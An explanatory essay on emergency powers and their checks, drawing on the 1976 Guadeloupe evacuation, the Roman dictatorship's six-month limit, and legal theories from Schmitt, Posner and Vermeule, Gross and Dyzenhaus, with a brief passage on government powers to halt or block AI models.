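# Emergency powers, sunset clauses and other checks on measures justified by a threat

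## What emergency powers are and what can limit them

An emergency power is one that a government's executive branch may use only while a declaration of emergency is in force or a stated danger exists. Most constitutions grant such powers, and many restrict when, how far and for how long the executive may use them.

In August 1976, officials in Guadeloupe, a French territory in the Caribbean, had to decide whether to order an evacuation before they could be certain of the threat. The island's volcano, La Soufrière, had been producing earthquakes for a year and explosions since July. On 10 August a visiting volcanologist put the chance that magma was present at one in four and, if it was, the chance of a large eruption at one in two. Days later other scientists reported fresh volcanic glass in the ash, a sign of new magma near the surface. Only an evacuation would protect the towns below,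 and a complete one took about three days, according to Beauducel (2008), so the prefect, the French state's representative on the island, could not wait for certainty. On 15 August the prefect ordered 73,600 people out. *Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano, Guadeloupe, 1975–77* (Hincks, Komorowski and colleagues, 2014) reconstructs this sequence day by day. No large eruption followed, nobody died, and the "fresh" glass turned out to be debris from an eruption in about 1530. People stayed away for four to six months. *Improving crisis decision-making at times of uncertain volcanic unrest (Guadeloupe, 1976)* (Komorowski, Hincks and colleagues, 2015) estimates the cost at about 60% of the island's annual GDP.

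The evacuation was a threat-licensed measure, meaning that it was justified by a harm that experts said might be coming, not one that had happened. Threat-licensed measures and emergency powers overlap, but either can occur without the other. A government that requisitions trucks after an earthquake is using an emergency power against a harm that has already happened, while a health inspector who closes a kitchen before anyone falls ill is acting on a threat under ordinary law. The hard cases are those in which the power is exceptional and the harm is still a forecast.

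### Why legal systems provide for them

Most constitutions provide for emergencies. Of the forty covered in Horváth's *Emergency Regimes in the European Constitutions* (2025), only those of Monaco and of Bosnia and Herzegovina don't mention them at all. Worldwide, about 90% of constitutions have explicit emergency provisions, according to Bjørnskov and Voigt's *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, and at least 137 countries declared a state of emergency at least once between 1985 and 2014.

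The usual reason for emergency powers is speed. Legislatures act slowly and are sometimes out of session. Congress was not sitting when the American Civil War began in April 1861, and President Lincoln blockaded the southern ports and enlarged the army and navy without it. He asked for approval in July, and Congress ratified the increases in the forces, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* (2021). Secrecy is another reason, though it applies to fewer cases. American presidents have often used emergency powers to freeze foreign assets, and if a legislature debated a freeze in public for a week, the owner could move the money before it took effect.

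Then there are the events nobody planned for. The constitutional scholar Edward Corwin described emergencies as conditions without enough "stability or recurrency" for a government to handle them by rule. The Covid-19 pandemic bore this out. Even states with wide emergency laws on the books passed new ones in 2020, which Alivizatos, Bílková and colleagues (2020), in *Respect for Democracy, Human Rights and the Rule of Law*, took as a sign that few if any governments thought their existing laws adequate. (They were writing as members of the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law.)

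Corwin's description implies that what counts as an emergency depends partly on what the law has already prepared for. The Congressional Research Service leaves natural disasters out of its account of national emergencies because standing relief programmes now deal with them under set rules. Alivizatos and colleagues likewise hold that a government should declare an emergency only if its normal powers are not enough. A legislature that writes good ordinary rules for a danger in advance therefore leaves less scope for emergency powers.

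The case for limiting emergency powers starts from the same features that make them useful. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026), a critique of recent American practice, describes the powers as "easy to trigger and hard to unwind".

### Five questions

A check is any rule or body that limits when, how far or how long the executive uses emergency power. Every check works by fixing the answer to at least one of five questions:

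- Who decides that an emergency exists?
- On what trigger?
- What may the government then do?
- For how long?
- Who looks at it afterwards?

Bjørnskov and Voigt count six, because they ask separately who wields the powers and who can end the emergency.

In Guadeloupe the prefect decided. In most constitutions the decision takes the form of a declaration, which formally establishes that an emergency exists and makes emergency powers available. The power to declare usually belongs to one person, and it has become more concentrated in the head of state, who could declare an emergency under 59% of constitutions with emergency provisions in 1950 and 81% in 2017. Over the same period, the share that required another body to approve the declaration also rose, from 44% to 56%.

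The trigger is the condition that must hold before the executive may use the power. Constitutional triggers have become broader. About 7% of constitutions with emergency provisions named disasters as a ground in 1950, and almost 38% did in 2017. In American federal law, the trigger can be no more than the president's own declaration. NPR's *Trump is invoking emergency powers at a record rate* (2025) explains that Congress has never defined "emergency", and by Diamond's count, nearly 100 statutory powers require only that the president has declared one. Such a trigger sets no limit beyond specifying who decides. The trigger in Guadeloupe was not much stricter. France's president had asked in May 1976 for a policy of zero risk, and almost any evidence of danger meets that standard.

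Limits can apply to both a government's emergency powers and the individual orders it issues under them, such as an instruction to leave a town. In 2017, 69% of constitutions with emergency provisions allowed the government to suspend some basic rights. European doctrine limits such measures through proportionality, which for Alivizatos and colleagues means that a state with several workable measures should choose the less radical ones. One way to make an order less radical is to limit the area it covers. In September 1976, a new risk map showed less danger in parts of Guadeloupe's evacuated zone, and the prefect reopened them but kept the towns nearest the volcano closed.

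A time limit can restrict how long a measure lasts by setting a fixed end date for an office, a declaration or an order. The Roman Republic limited its dictators to six months. The share of modern constitutions that set a period for the emergency and require the legislature to approve any extension rose from just under 19% in 1979 to about 36% in 2017, so most still lack such a rule. The timeline that Hincks and colleagues compiled lists no preset end date for the August evacuation order, which officials relaxed district by district and ended on 15 December.

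The French government called in an international committee of scientists to review the August decision. The committee met in mid-November, endorsed the decision and advised that people could go home. Elsewhere, legislatures, courts and independent reviewers do this job. Legal traditions differ on when the review happens, which matters a great deal to anyone living under a mistaken order. Under the French "state of siege", the legislature watches while the emergency is still running, whereas under British martial law the courts judge the government's conduct once the emergency is over.

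Written answers to the five questions are a poor guide to how a government will behave. Bjørnskov and Voigt score constitutions on an index from 0 to 1, where 1 means the text puts no effective limit on the executive in an emergency. Democracies and autocracies both average 0.31. One explanation they consider is that autocrats overstep the text without consequences. Whatever the reason, a government's record of using emergency powers should count for more than the wording.

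### Three things that can expire

News that a government's emergency powers "have expired" can mean that the statute, the declaration or an individual order has ended, since each has its own lifespan.

Suppose a parliament passes a Dam Safety Act that lets a minister clear the land below a dangerous dam while a declaration of emergency is in force. Each declaration lasts 90 days. The Act also has a sunset clause, a provision that makes all or part of a statute expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. In this Act, the date is 31 December 2031. On 1 March 2030, the minister declares an emergency at a cracked dam. On 10 March, the minister orders the residents of the village below it to leave until further notice.

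If engineers repair the dam in April and the minister withdraws the evacuation order, the villagers go home. But the declaration remains in force until the end of May, so the minister can evacuate the village again before then without a new declaration.

Or suppose that the repair drags on and nobody renews the declaration, so the emergency legally ends at the end of May. Whether the villagers may return depends on how the Act is worded. If it allows orders only during a declaration, the order ends too and they may go home. If it keeps an order in force until the minister revokes it, the village stays empty even though the emergency is legally over.

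The Act itself lapses at the end of 2031, and the minister can then issue no more declarations or orders under it. An order from that November might still survive if the Act contains a savings clause, which lets some activity continue after the power behind it has expired. The Patriot Act, the American surveillance law of 2001, had such a clause.

Real systems mix these lifespans. The US Economic Stabilization Act of 1970 let the president control wages and prices, and the statute itself expired in 1974. Many other American emergency statutes are permanent but lie dormant until a declaration activates them. A Senate committee counted about 470 emergency provisions in 1973, the great majority of them dormant in this way. Powers under a permanent statute last as long as the declaration, which a president can extend. President Trump declared a "national energy emergency" in January 2025 and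 extended it for another year in January 2026. Diamond notes that the extension came without further explanation.

The Venice Commission (2020), in its collected opinions on states of emergency, covers the duration of the emergency and the duration of the measures under separate headings, and holds that emergency measures must not outlast the emergency. Under that principle, the villagers in the dam example would go home in the summer of 2030, but only if the Act included it or a court was willing to apply it.

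### False alarms and missed alarms

A false alarm is acting on a threat that was not real. A missed alarm is failing to act on one that was.

The 1976 evacuation in Guadeloupe is not a clear example of a false alarm, though people usually remember it as one. On the more widely accepted account, magma did rise beneath the volcano that year and then stalled. Hincks and colleagues had seven volcanologists estimate the probabilities linking what scientists could observe in 1976 to what might have been happening underground, then entered the observations into the resulting model. For 31 August, it gave a probability of about 0.4 to a magmatic eruption and 0.5 to no eruption. They conclude that the evidence could have supported the evacuation. The figures are uncertain, because Hincks and colleagues were on the panel themselves and, as they admit, nobody could fully return to the state of knowledge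 of 1976. Still, the figures make it hard to call the order a blunder just because the volcano went quiet.

Nine years later, the Colombian government made the opposite error at Nevado del Ruiz. Scientists had warned that mudflows could bury towns below the volcano, but the government would not bear the cost of an early evacuation that might prove unnecessary. On 13 November 1985, mudflows killed about 23,000 people.

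A little arithmetic shows why the two errors pull against each other. Let acting cost *C* whatever happens, and let failing to act cost *L* if the disaster comes, which it does with probability *p*. Suppose too that acting in time avoids the whole of *L*. Acting is then the cheaper course when *pL* is greater than *C*, that is, when

$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

The odds given to the prefect on 10 August multiply to 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. On those odds an evacuation was worth ordering if the loss it would avert was more than eight times its cost. That was a reasonable thing to believe on an island whose neighbour, Martinique, had lost 30,000 people to an eruption in 1902. (The prefect's own public estimate, on 16 August, was one chance in 10,000 that nothing would happen. Officials who have already given a drastic order have every reason to sound certain, and this is part of why somebody else should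 look at the evidence.)

A strict trigger, or a second body that must approve, in effect raises the *p* at which the government can act, so false alarms become rarer and missed alarms more common. Delay has the same effect, even if unintended. If there are five days of useful warning and clearing the towns takes three, a panel that needs a week to decide makes it impossible to evacuate in time.

Time limits reduce *C* instead. An order that lapses after 30 days unless officials justify it again does less harm when the alarm is false, so a government can justify acting on weaker evidence. However, the order may lapse at the renewal date while the danger remains. Only better evidence can reduce both errors together. Los Alamos, an American government laboratory, reported that an ash sample from July contained no fresh glass, but not until 19 September, five weeks after the evacuation. It is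 doubtful that an earlier report would have changed the prefect's mind, since the earthquakes were still getting worse.

For artificial intelligence, the drastic measures are ordering that a model (the trained program at the core of an AI system) be shut down or slowed, halting or capping the training of new models, and blocking a model's release. Bills before the US Congress in 2026 would create the power to block a release. When these measures rest on a forecast of what a model might do, they are threat-licensed in the same sense as the evacuation. But people who leave a volcano can still see whether it erupts, while officials who stop a model before it does any harm may have no way to tell a false alarm from a success.

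## The Roman dictatorship and its six-month limit

The most famous time limit on emergency power belongs to the Roman dictatorship. From 501 to 202 BC the Roman Republic regularly appointed one man to deal with a particular danger and expected him to step down once he had done so. His title, "dictator", was that of a lawful official and did not yet mean a tyrant. Devereaux (2022), in *Collections*, counts about 85 terms in those three centuries and no seizures of power. Political writers since the Renaissance have often credited this record to a rule that no dictator could serve for more than six months. Several recent scholars think the rule mattered much less, and some doubt that there was a fixed rule.

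### How the office worked

In ordinary times, Roman voters chose two consuls each year to lead the government and the armies, and either consul could veto the other. Sharing power this way protected the Romans against another king, but it could also leave them deadlocked in the middle of a war. The dictatorship allowed them to avoid that deadlock. Rome had no written constitution, so historians reconstruct the procedure from what the Romans did on each occasion.

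The appointment of a dictator usually began in the Senate, a council of former magistrates that could advise but not command. The senators had no fixed rule for when a dictator was needed, so they judged each danger as it came. If it seemed serious enough, they advised the consuls to name one, and the consuls nearly always complied. Devereaux finds one refusal, in 431 BC, which ended when the tribunes, officials who protected ordinary citizens, forced the consuls to comply.

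One of the consuls then named a dictator, and he could choose anybody except himself. The rule separated the person who conferred the power from the person who used it. It also gave a consul some reason not to exaggerate a danger, since a dictator would rank above him. It did not guarantee a good or disinterested choice. In 431 BC the consuls drew lots for the right to choose, and the winner named his father-in-law. In 249 BC Publius Claudius Pulcher, furious that the Senate wanted a dictator because of his failures in command, named his freedman (a former slave), Claudius Glicia. The appointment was valid and Glicia's name went onto the official list, but he had to resign.

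The Romans appointed every dictator for a stated task, usually a war, for which the formula was "for the business to be done". Dictators also held elections while the consuls were away, organised games, and drove a ritual nail into the wall of Jupiter's temple. A dictator had almost complete power within his task, but not necessarily beyond it. In 494 BC Manius Valerius, appointed for a military crisis, beat the enemy and then urged the Senate to compromise with the plebs, the citizens outside the patrician aristocracy. When the senators refused, he told them that his powers could not settle a quarrel at home, and resigned.

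On the traditional account, a dictator left office when he finished his task or after six months, whichever came first. The consuls and other magistrates stayed in office under his orders. He could propose laws to a citizens' assembly but could not make them alone, and to stay on past his term he would have needed the cooperation of colleagues who had strong reasons to refuse. It is less clear how far anyone could obstruct him during his term. Devereaux says the tribunes were outside the dictator's power, while Kalyvas, in *Dictatorship*, says a dictator could override their veto and deny citizens their right of appeal.

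Devereaux argues that, with so short a term, a dictator gained little by staying in office, and an ambitious man did better to solve the crisis quickly, resign conspicuously early and benefit from the reputation this earned him.

### Cincinnatus

The standard example is Lucius Quinctius Cincinnatus, who became dictator in 458 BC. Livy tells the story in his history of Rome, *Ab urbe condita*. The Aequi, a neighbouring people, surrounded a consul and his army inside the Roman camp. Five horsemen escaped and brought the news to Rome, where people panicked as if the city itself were under siege. The other consul returned but could not handle the emergency, so the Romans agreed to make Cincinnatus dictator. The Senate's messengers found him ploughing his farm. He called up every man of military age, surrounded the Aequi and made them surrender. He resigned on the sixteenth day, although he could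 have stayed in office for six months.

Little of this is historically certain. Livy wrote more than four centuries later, and van den Berge, in *Roman Dictatorship*, points out that Livy meant his stories chiefly as examples of good and bad character, although scholars now credit him with more fact than they once did. Some historians think the whole campaign is an invention, because it resembles two later ones too closely. A second dictatorship in 439 BC, which lasted 21 days, may have been held by a relative.

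Admirers of Cincinnatus also tend to leave out his politics. He was a determined opponent of the plebs, and in one account he used his fifteen days in power to put on trial a man who had accused his son, which had nothing to do with rescuing an army. The story is better evidence of what later Romans thought a dictator should do than of what one did. It does fit the rest of the record in that dictators normally resigned early, though fifteen days was unusually short.

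### Machiavelli and the ten lawgivers

Niccolò Machiavelli turned the office into a model for modern republics. In chapter 34 of the first book of the *Discourses on Livy*, he argues that republics are slow to act because several people must agree before anything happens. In grave danger, a republic with no lawful way to act quickly will either keep its rules and fall or break them to survive. Breaking them may do good that day, but it sets a precedent for somebody with worse motives. Machiavelli therefore preferred, as Kalyvas puts it, to enlist the powers of a king for a short time and by law.

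Machiavelli thought the dictatorship was safe because the dictator's authority had limits. The dictator served for a short period and for a stated purpose, and he could do nothing to diminish the state, such as taking authority from the Senate or the people. In the same chapter, Machiavelli adds the condition that the Roman people were not yet corrupt. He also thought the consuls were allowed to choose the dictator because they would resent losing their place at the head of the city less if they had picked the man themselves.

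Chapter 35 deals with the decemvirs, ten men whom the Romans elected in 451 BC to write down their laws. In *Machiavelli Against Sovereignty*, Arum (2024) reads the two chapters together and contrasts the dictators' "limited authority" with the "absolute authority" of the decemvirs, whom neither laws nor other magistrates restrained. Rome had suspended the consulship and the tribunate while the ten governed, and citizens could not appeal against their decisions. In their second year the decemvirs ruled as tyrants and refused to leave office.

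The voters had chosen the decemvirs freely, and the decemvirs had a fixed term, so neither a lawful appointment nor an end date was a sufficient safeguard. Machiavelli's answer was partly that a year is already too long. The comparison with the dictatorship also suggests that an end date works only if other officials are still in office to enforce it. When a dictator's term ended, there were consuls, tribunes and a Senate to treat him as a private citizen, but there was nobody to do the same to the decemvirs.

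In 1762, Jean-Jacques Rousseau proposed a stricter version of the dictatorship than Machiavelli's, in which the dictator could suspend laws but not make them and had to leave office within six months. Rousseau thought the short term gave a dictator time to deal with the emergency but not to plan anything further.

In 1948 the American political scientist Clinton Rossiter called the Roman office the most successful emergency institution in recorded history and drew up eleven criteria for what he called constitutional dictatorship. Someone other than the future holder should decide to create it. Those who create it should provide for its end at the start, no measure taken under it should be permanent, and the holder should not be the one who decides when it is over. (Rossiter's phrase has since widened. Levinson and Balkin, in *Constitutional Dictatorship*, apply it to any system that lets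 someone issue binding orders free of timely legal checks, and find elements of it in the modern American presidency.)

Rome met the first of these criteria. Whether it met the last depends on whether the six-month limit was real. If it was, a dictatorship ended after six months even if the dictator thought the job was unfinished; otherwise, he decided when it was done.

### How much the six months mattered

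In the classic formal account, by the nineteenth-century historian Theodor Mommsen, a dictator had to leave office when the consul who had named him did, and after six months at the latest. Modern constitutional theorists have largely followed this account. In a 2004 article on emergency powers, John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino treated the dictatorship as the model of a power that stays within the constitution, because one authority confers it and another person uses it, and that person must restore the old order within a short time.

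The ancient record fits this account only loosely. Van den Berge cites counts by two other scholars. Marc de Wilde found that six of 94 recorded dictators seem to have stayed well beyond six months, and no surviving source mentions a controversy about it. Nomi Claire Lazar listed seven who passed laws that significantly changed the structure of government, which Machiavelli and Rousseau had both thought a dictator could not do. The historian Mark Wilson's *Dictator* (2022), as summarized in the *Bryn Mawr Classical Review*, argues that six months may have bound the first dictators, but that the limit probably fell into disuse once they had set the example of resigning as soon as the task was complete. Among 66 cases, Wilson finds one dictator who tried to stay beyond his mandate.

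If the calendar was not restraining these men, something else was. De Wilde, in *The Dictator's Trust* (2012), emphasises *fides*, the good faith that an official owed to those who had trusted him with power. *Fides* was a legal idea, but it was also a moral one and a goddess with a temple on the Capitol. A commander who betrayed it risked his standing with gods and neighbours, and sometimes a prosecution. Díaz Fernández (2023), in *Mark B. Wilson, Dictator. The Evolution of the Roman Dictatorship*, describes a chain of such trust, in which the Senate and people relied on the consul to pick the right man and the whole community relied on that man to finish and go. Lazar, in *The Rule of Law and the Roman Dictatorship* (2009), makes the general point that laws are only some of the means of constraining power, and that even an extreme emergency regime never depends entirely on one person's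 will. (The German jurist Carl Schmitt had implied that it could.)

De Wilde writes that informal restraints were "as important as" the formal ones, while Van den Berge thinks they were probably more important.

The more cautious version is better supported. In 88 of de Wilde's 94 cases, custom and the six-month limit pointed the same way, so those cases cannot show which one the dictators were obeying. Only the six overstays can help distinguish the two. They favour custom, since the limit failed and the Republic came to no harm, but six cases from a patchy record are few, and the silence of late sources about a controversy is weak evidence that there was none. The evidence about the time limit also does not undermine the other formal rules. Nobody in this dispute denies that a consul was barred from naming himself, or that the appointment carried a stated task. Some or all of Lazar's seven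 lawmakers may have put their bills to an assembly, which was allowed.

The clean record is also a little less impressive than it sounds, because many dictators had almost no opportunity to abuse the office. During the first two wars against Carthage alone, the Romans named twenty dictators just to hold elections.

Although the dictatorship preserved the constitution, it did not necessarily treat everyone well. Kalyvas follows the Greek historian Dionysius of Halicarnassus in describing the early dictatorship as a patrician weapon against the plebs. Wilson disagrees, and sees dictators in civil conflicts as arbitrators who promoted reform and punished only the leaders. The sources are too poor to settle the dispute. But an office can leave the constitution unchanged and still be used by one class against another, and a time limit only shortens that use.

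### Sulla, Caesar and their armies

After 202 BC the Romans stopped appointing dictators for about 120 years. Their wars had moved overseas, where a six-month commander was little use, so they relied increasingly on proconsuls, who held a consul's powers in a distant province, had no colleague to veto them, and could keep the same army for years. The Romans had in effect replaced the dictatorship with an ordinary office that had much weaker checks.

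By the time Lucius Cornelius Sulla took Rome in 82 BC, he had commanded much of the same army for more than five years and had already marched it on the city once. One consul was dead and the other had fled, so custom called for an *interrex*, a five-day official whose only job was to hold new elections. Sulla made the *interrex* propose a law instead, and the assembly passed it while Sulla's soldiers were killing his opponents by the thousand.

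The law made Sulla dictator "for reforming the constitution of the Republic", a task no dictator had been given before. It set no end date and allowed him to legislate by decree, expel senators and ignore the tribunes. Each of the old checks had gone or become a formality. The appointer and the dictator were still different people, but the *interrex* who proposed the appointment was acting on Sulla's instructions.

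Julius Caesar became dictator by the same method in 49 BC, after nearly a decade in command in Gaul, through a law proposed by a friendly magistrate. His dictatorship was renewed several times, and in February 44 he became dictator for life. Assassins killed him on 15 March, and Mark Antony then passed a law that made it a capital offence to propose or accept the dictatorship.

Sulla did not strictly break the six-month limit, despite the common claim that he did, because the law that appointed him left it out. Wilson takes Sulla's long tenure as evidence that no such rule existed, because Sulla would not have risked making all his acts invalid. This argument is weak because an assembly had just voted him an unlimited term with his army close by. Sulla's resignation is better evidence for the informal view. Nobody could have forced him out, yet he left once he thought his task was complete,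 as the old dictators had. By then he had killed his enemies and rewritten the constitution to his liking, so the custom survived but protected very little.

Devereaux's explanation is more practical than the formal or informal one. The early dictators could not have overthrown the Republic even if they had wanted to. They led a militia of citizens and would have had to persuade those citizens to abolish their own assemblies. Six months was also too short to win the kind of loyalty that Sulla had from his soldiers. On this account, the six-month limit mattered more by keeping soldiers from becoming attached to one man than by setting a deadline. The limit worked only while every other command was short too. Sulla and Caesar both marched on Rome as consul or proconsul, and became dictator only after they had won.

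### What a statute can copy

*Dictatorship in the American Founding* (Lebovitz, 2025) shows that American revolutionaries experimented extensively during the War of Independence, in the states and nationally, with emergency government based explicitly on the Roman dictatorship. Thomas Jefferson wrote that in December 1776 members of Virginia's House of Delegates proposed a dictator with every legislative, executive and judicial power (reprinted by the blog Fabius Maximus in *We’re drifting towards tyranny, again*, 2012). Jefferson was hostile to the proposal, but if his account is fair, the office would have resembled the decemvirs' more than the dictatorship Cincinnatus held.

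The 1787 US Constitution did not include an office like the Roman dictatorship, but fear of concentrated power was not the main reason. Jefferson, Alexander Hamilton and John Adams all argued for a permanent executive strong enough to get through an emergency without a special office. Some opponents of the Constitution thought a Roman dictator would be safer because his term was limited to six months.

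A Roman dictator came from outside the current government and went home afterwards, so resigning ended his power and earned him honour. That incentive is hard to reproduce in a modern state. An American president who ends an emergency remains president, with fewer powers and usually little public credit for giving them up. A statute that ends the declaration on a fixed date doesn't give the president the Roman dictator's motive for ending it early.

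Several other features of the dictatorship can be written into law. A statute can bar the person who will use a power from declaring the emergency, and modern rules that require a legislature's approval partly achieve this. It can also confine the power to a written task, set a maximum term, and forbid permanent changes to the law. It can keep the legislature and courts open throughout, a safeguard Rome lacked under the decemvirs.

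The rule that the office ends with the task is hard to apply when the danger is a forecast. Everyone could see when the Aequi had surrendered, but someone who holds power because of a predicted danger can always say that it has not passed yet. The fixed end date therefore matters more than it did in Rome.

Legislators can limit how long any one person commands the people who enforce orders, in ordinary offices as well as emergency ones. The Romans abandoned that limit decades before Sulla revived the dictatorship. But no statute can create the shared expectation that a decent person hands power back, make colleagues ready to stop obeying someone who doesn't, or make soldiers refuse an order to march on the capital.

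## Whether law can restrain a government in an emergency

Historians disagree about whether Roman dictators gave up power because of a legal limit or because of custom. Legal theorists disagree similarly about modern governments. Some think no rule can bind the person who decides that an emergency exists, while others think politics restrains governments more than law does. A third group wants officials to break the law openly when they must and answer for it afterwards, and a fourth thinks good institutions can keep officials within the law throughout. Anyone drafting a check has to take a side, because a frightened government could ignore a trigger or a time limit if the law can't restrain it.

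### Whoever decides is sovereign

Carl Schmitt (1922), in *Political Theology*, gave the most sweeping reason for thinking that law must fail. He was a leading jurist of the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy from 1919 to 1933, and he began with a definition: "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." An exception is a danger so extreme that the state suspends its ordinary legal order to deal with it. To "decide on" it means to decide both whether it exists and what to do about it. The argument has four steps:

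1. Legal rules presuppose a normal situation, and no rule applies to chaos.
2. Nobody can list in advance what an extreme emergency will look like or what it will take to end it.
3. A constitution can therefore name the person who may act in such an emergency, but it cannot limit what that person does.
4. Whoever decides that the emergency exists, and how to meet it, holds the highest power in the state.

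Liberal constitutions do not recognise any such person, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt* points out, but Schmitt thought one still existed under them. His example was Article 48 of the Weimar constitution, which allowed the president to take "necessary measures" to restore public security and to suspend certain listed rights. Parliament could demand at any time that he stop. Most German lawyers thought the president could suspend only the listed rights. Schmitt thought the power itself was unlimited, though parliament had some control over when the president used it.

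The fact that emergencies can't all be predicted does not mean that law cannot restrain a government during one. Law can specify who may act, for how long, and what nobody may ever do, without predicting the emergency. A city council cannot foresee every fire, but it can let firefighters break down any door and still forbid them to keep what they find inside. Roman senators had no list of future dangers either, yet a consul could not name himself dictator.

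Schmitt anticipated this objection. He accepted that time limits, mutual control and lists of powers would make the question of sovereignty less important, but denied that they would remove it, because in an extreme enough case somebody has to decide whether to keep to the limits. He also followed the sixteenth-century French jurist Jean Bodin, who held that the sovereign could not share this decision. Bodin thought it absurd that a prince should have to consult a senate before suspending a law, since prince and people would then take turns at ruling. Most constitutions that provide for emergencies now have the arrangement he rejected and require a second body to approve the declaration.

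The remaining part of the argument is that a determined ruler with an army can ignore any limit, as Sulla had already shown. A drafter needs to know how often rulers do so and whether a good limit makes it rarer, and the argument doesn't establish either.

Schmitt's own career is awkward for his theory. In 1932 he wanted President Hindenburg to use his full powers to keep the Nazis and the Communists from capturing the state. In May 1933 he joined the Nazi Party, and by the end of the year he was president of its association of jurists. His conduct doesn't settle whether the theory is right, but under a theory concerned only with who decides, there is no legal ground for objecting when the wrong person does.

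### Trusting the executive and the voters

Two American law professors reach a similar view of legal checks from much less dramatic premises. Posner and Vermeule (2003), in *Accommodating Emergencies*, defend the deference that American courts have usually shown in wartime. Deference is the practice by which courts or legislators accept the executive's judgement of a threat. They developed the case in two books, *Terror in the Balance* (2007) and *The Executive Unbound* (2010). Put together, it runs:

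1. Once a government has made every change that would improve both security and liberty, it can have more of one only by giving up some of the other.
2. In an emergency, security measures are worth more, so the best balance shifts towards security.
3. The executive can find the new balance faster and better than judges or legislators can.
4. Judges and legislators should therefore defer to it.
5. Legal checks restrain the executive very little in any case. Public opinion and elections restrain it more.

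Vermeule (2014), in *Security and Liberty*, explains the first premise with a curve he calls the security–liberty frontier. An airport search that humiliates passengers and misses weapons lies below the frontier, because a better search would improve both security and liberty. On the frontier, no such improvement is left. This is close to true by definition, and critics have had little success against it. But in practice, a minister who says "we must give up some liberty" rarely shows that the government has reached the frontier.

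The third premise is more open to attack. The Brennan Center's *Foolish Deference* lists three criticisms that Posner and Vermeule reject: that executives panic, that an executive elected by a majority puts the burden on minorities, and that emergencies permanently enlarge executive power. Another review, which shares the title of the 2007 book, *Terror in the Balance*, grants that officials mean well but says judges should still make sure that each action is reasonable, as they would with any other agency. Someone who accepts that the executive knows more than a judge can still want the judge to ask what it knows. Vermeule (2008) himself applies a stricter standard than simple trust, asking whether the executive has more power than it would have been given by a "rational legislature", one that revises its view of the risk as evidence comes in.

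The fifth premise is a claim about facts. Summarizing the 2010 book in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Eric Posner, Guest-Blogging About Executive Unbound*, Posner writes that Congress and the courts now play "only a marginal role". Aziz Huq (2012), in *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)*, replies with an example from the financial crisis. On 25 September 2008, the Treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, and the chairman of the Federal Reserve told congressional leaders that the Fed had reached the limits of its legal authority and that only new legislation could prevent a depression. After the meeting broke up in disarray, Paulson went down on one knee in front of Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, and begged for Congress to act.

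If law hardly binds the executive, it is hard to see why Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson knelt before House Speaker Nancy Pelosi in 2008 to plead for her support for the bank bailout. The subject was technical, few members of Congress understood it, and the need was urgent, so Congress should have mattered least then. Huq reports Posner and Vermeule's answer that Congress "pushed back somewhat" while events and the executive's proposals drove the outcome. He responds that events were driving the executive too. He also points out that Congress stopped President Obama from emptying the prison at Guantánamo Bay by forbidding the Pentagon to spend money on transfers. He concludes that law and politics work together, because a president's opponents can do much more when they hold a formal power.

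However, Huq's clearest cases (the bank rescue, the Guantánamo transfers and the 2011 dispute over federal borrowing) were all about money, which the executive cannot spend or borrow without a statute. Issuing an order to detain a man or close a factory takes almost no money. Huq cites research finding that Congress also influences wars through bills and hearings, so its power isn't purely financial. But his evidence against the fifth premise is strongest where the executive needs something only a legislature can supply, and an executive that already has the power to give an order needs much less from the legislature.

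### Breaking the law openly

Oren Gross (2003), in *Chaos and Rules*, wrote in the aftermath of the attacks of 11 September 2001. He agrees that constitutions have rarely stopped a government in a crisis, but he draws a very different lesson from it:

1. Faced with a grave enough danger, officials will do what they think necessary even if it is illegal.
2. If judges and legislators adapt the law to permit this, the adapted law survives the danger and officials use it for other purposes.
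3. If everyone pretends instead that nothing has changed, people learn that the law doesn't count when it matters.
4. It is therefore better to leave the law alone. An official who has to break it should say so publicly and let the public ratify the act or punish it.
5. An official who can't be sure of ratification will break the law only when the stakes are very high.

The public can ratify an official's actions after the fact. Legislators can pass an act of indemnity to shield officials from liability, prosecutors can decline to charge them, juries can acquit them, and voters can re-elect them. Gross insists on separating what the official should have done from whether it was wrong, so somebody can do the right thing in an emergency and still owe amends for it.

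His best illustration is George Little, an American naval captain during hostilities with France. Congress had authorised the navy to seize ships sailing *to* French ports. President Adams's order also covered ships coming *from* them, and Little followed it when he captured a Danish-flagged vessel leaving France. The Supreme Court held that a president's order could not make the seizure lawful, so Little had to pay damages himself. Congress later repaid him, which left the law as it was without ruining a man who had acted in good faith. But the case supports only half of the model, because Little was obeying an order from his commander-in-chief rather than knowingly breaking the law and announcing it.

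People who knowingly break the law seldom say so publicly. Thomas Jefferson, Gross's main model, believed that his purchase of Louisiana in 1803 went beyond the Constitution, but he admitted this in a private letter. Lincoln came closer to a public admission when he asked Congress to ratify his first Civil War measures, "whether strictly legal or not". Later presidents have preferred to argue that the Constitution already gave them whatever power they used, which lets them take the same actions without admitting any illegality.

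The threat of punishment is also weaker than the fifth premise requires. Andrew Jackson paid a $1,000 fine for ignoring a court order and jailing the judge at New Orleans in 1815, and Congress took 29 years to return it. By 2003, however, as Gross admits, the government paid almost automatically when a federal official was held personally liable for violating someone's constitutional rights.

Gross replies that uncertainty deters people even when the odds are in their favour. Officials in a country with an old and respected constitution feel uneasy about breaking a clear legal rule, and knowing that they will have to give reasons afterwards limits what they are willing to do. This is believable for a ship's captain or a police officer, but less so for a president whose advisers can reinterpret the rule.

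The model is also incomplete because it applies only in "appropriate circumstances", which Gross openly declines to define. In his main example, the police hold a woman who they are "absolutely certain" has planted a bomb in a shopping mall. He knows that real cases are less clear, and expects the public to debate the doubts when it decides whether to ratify the action. The model therefore gives little guidance to someone who has to act on a forecast.

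### Keeping emergencies within the law

The legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus thinks that this gives up on law too early. In *The Constitution of Law* (2006), he argues that governments can meet emergencies lawfully if they build the right institutions:

1. Acting lawfully takes more than a statute to point to. Officials must also meet standards such as fairness and reasonableness, and give reasons that somebody independent can test.
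2. Legislators, officials and judges can design bodies that apply those standards in an emergency, even to secret evidence.
3. A check that exists in form but lets the government do as it likes makes lawless conduct look lawful.
4. Such a check is worse than none at all, because without one everybody can at least see that the law has run out.

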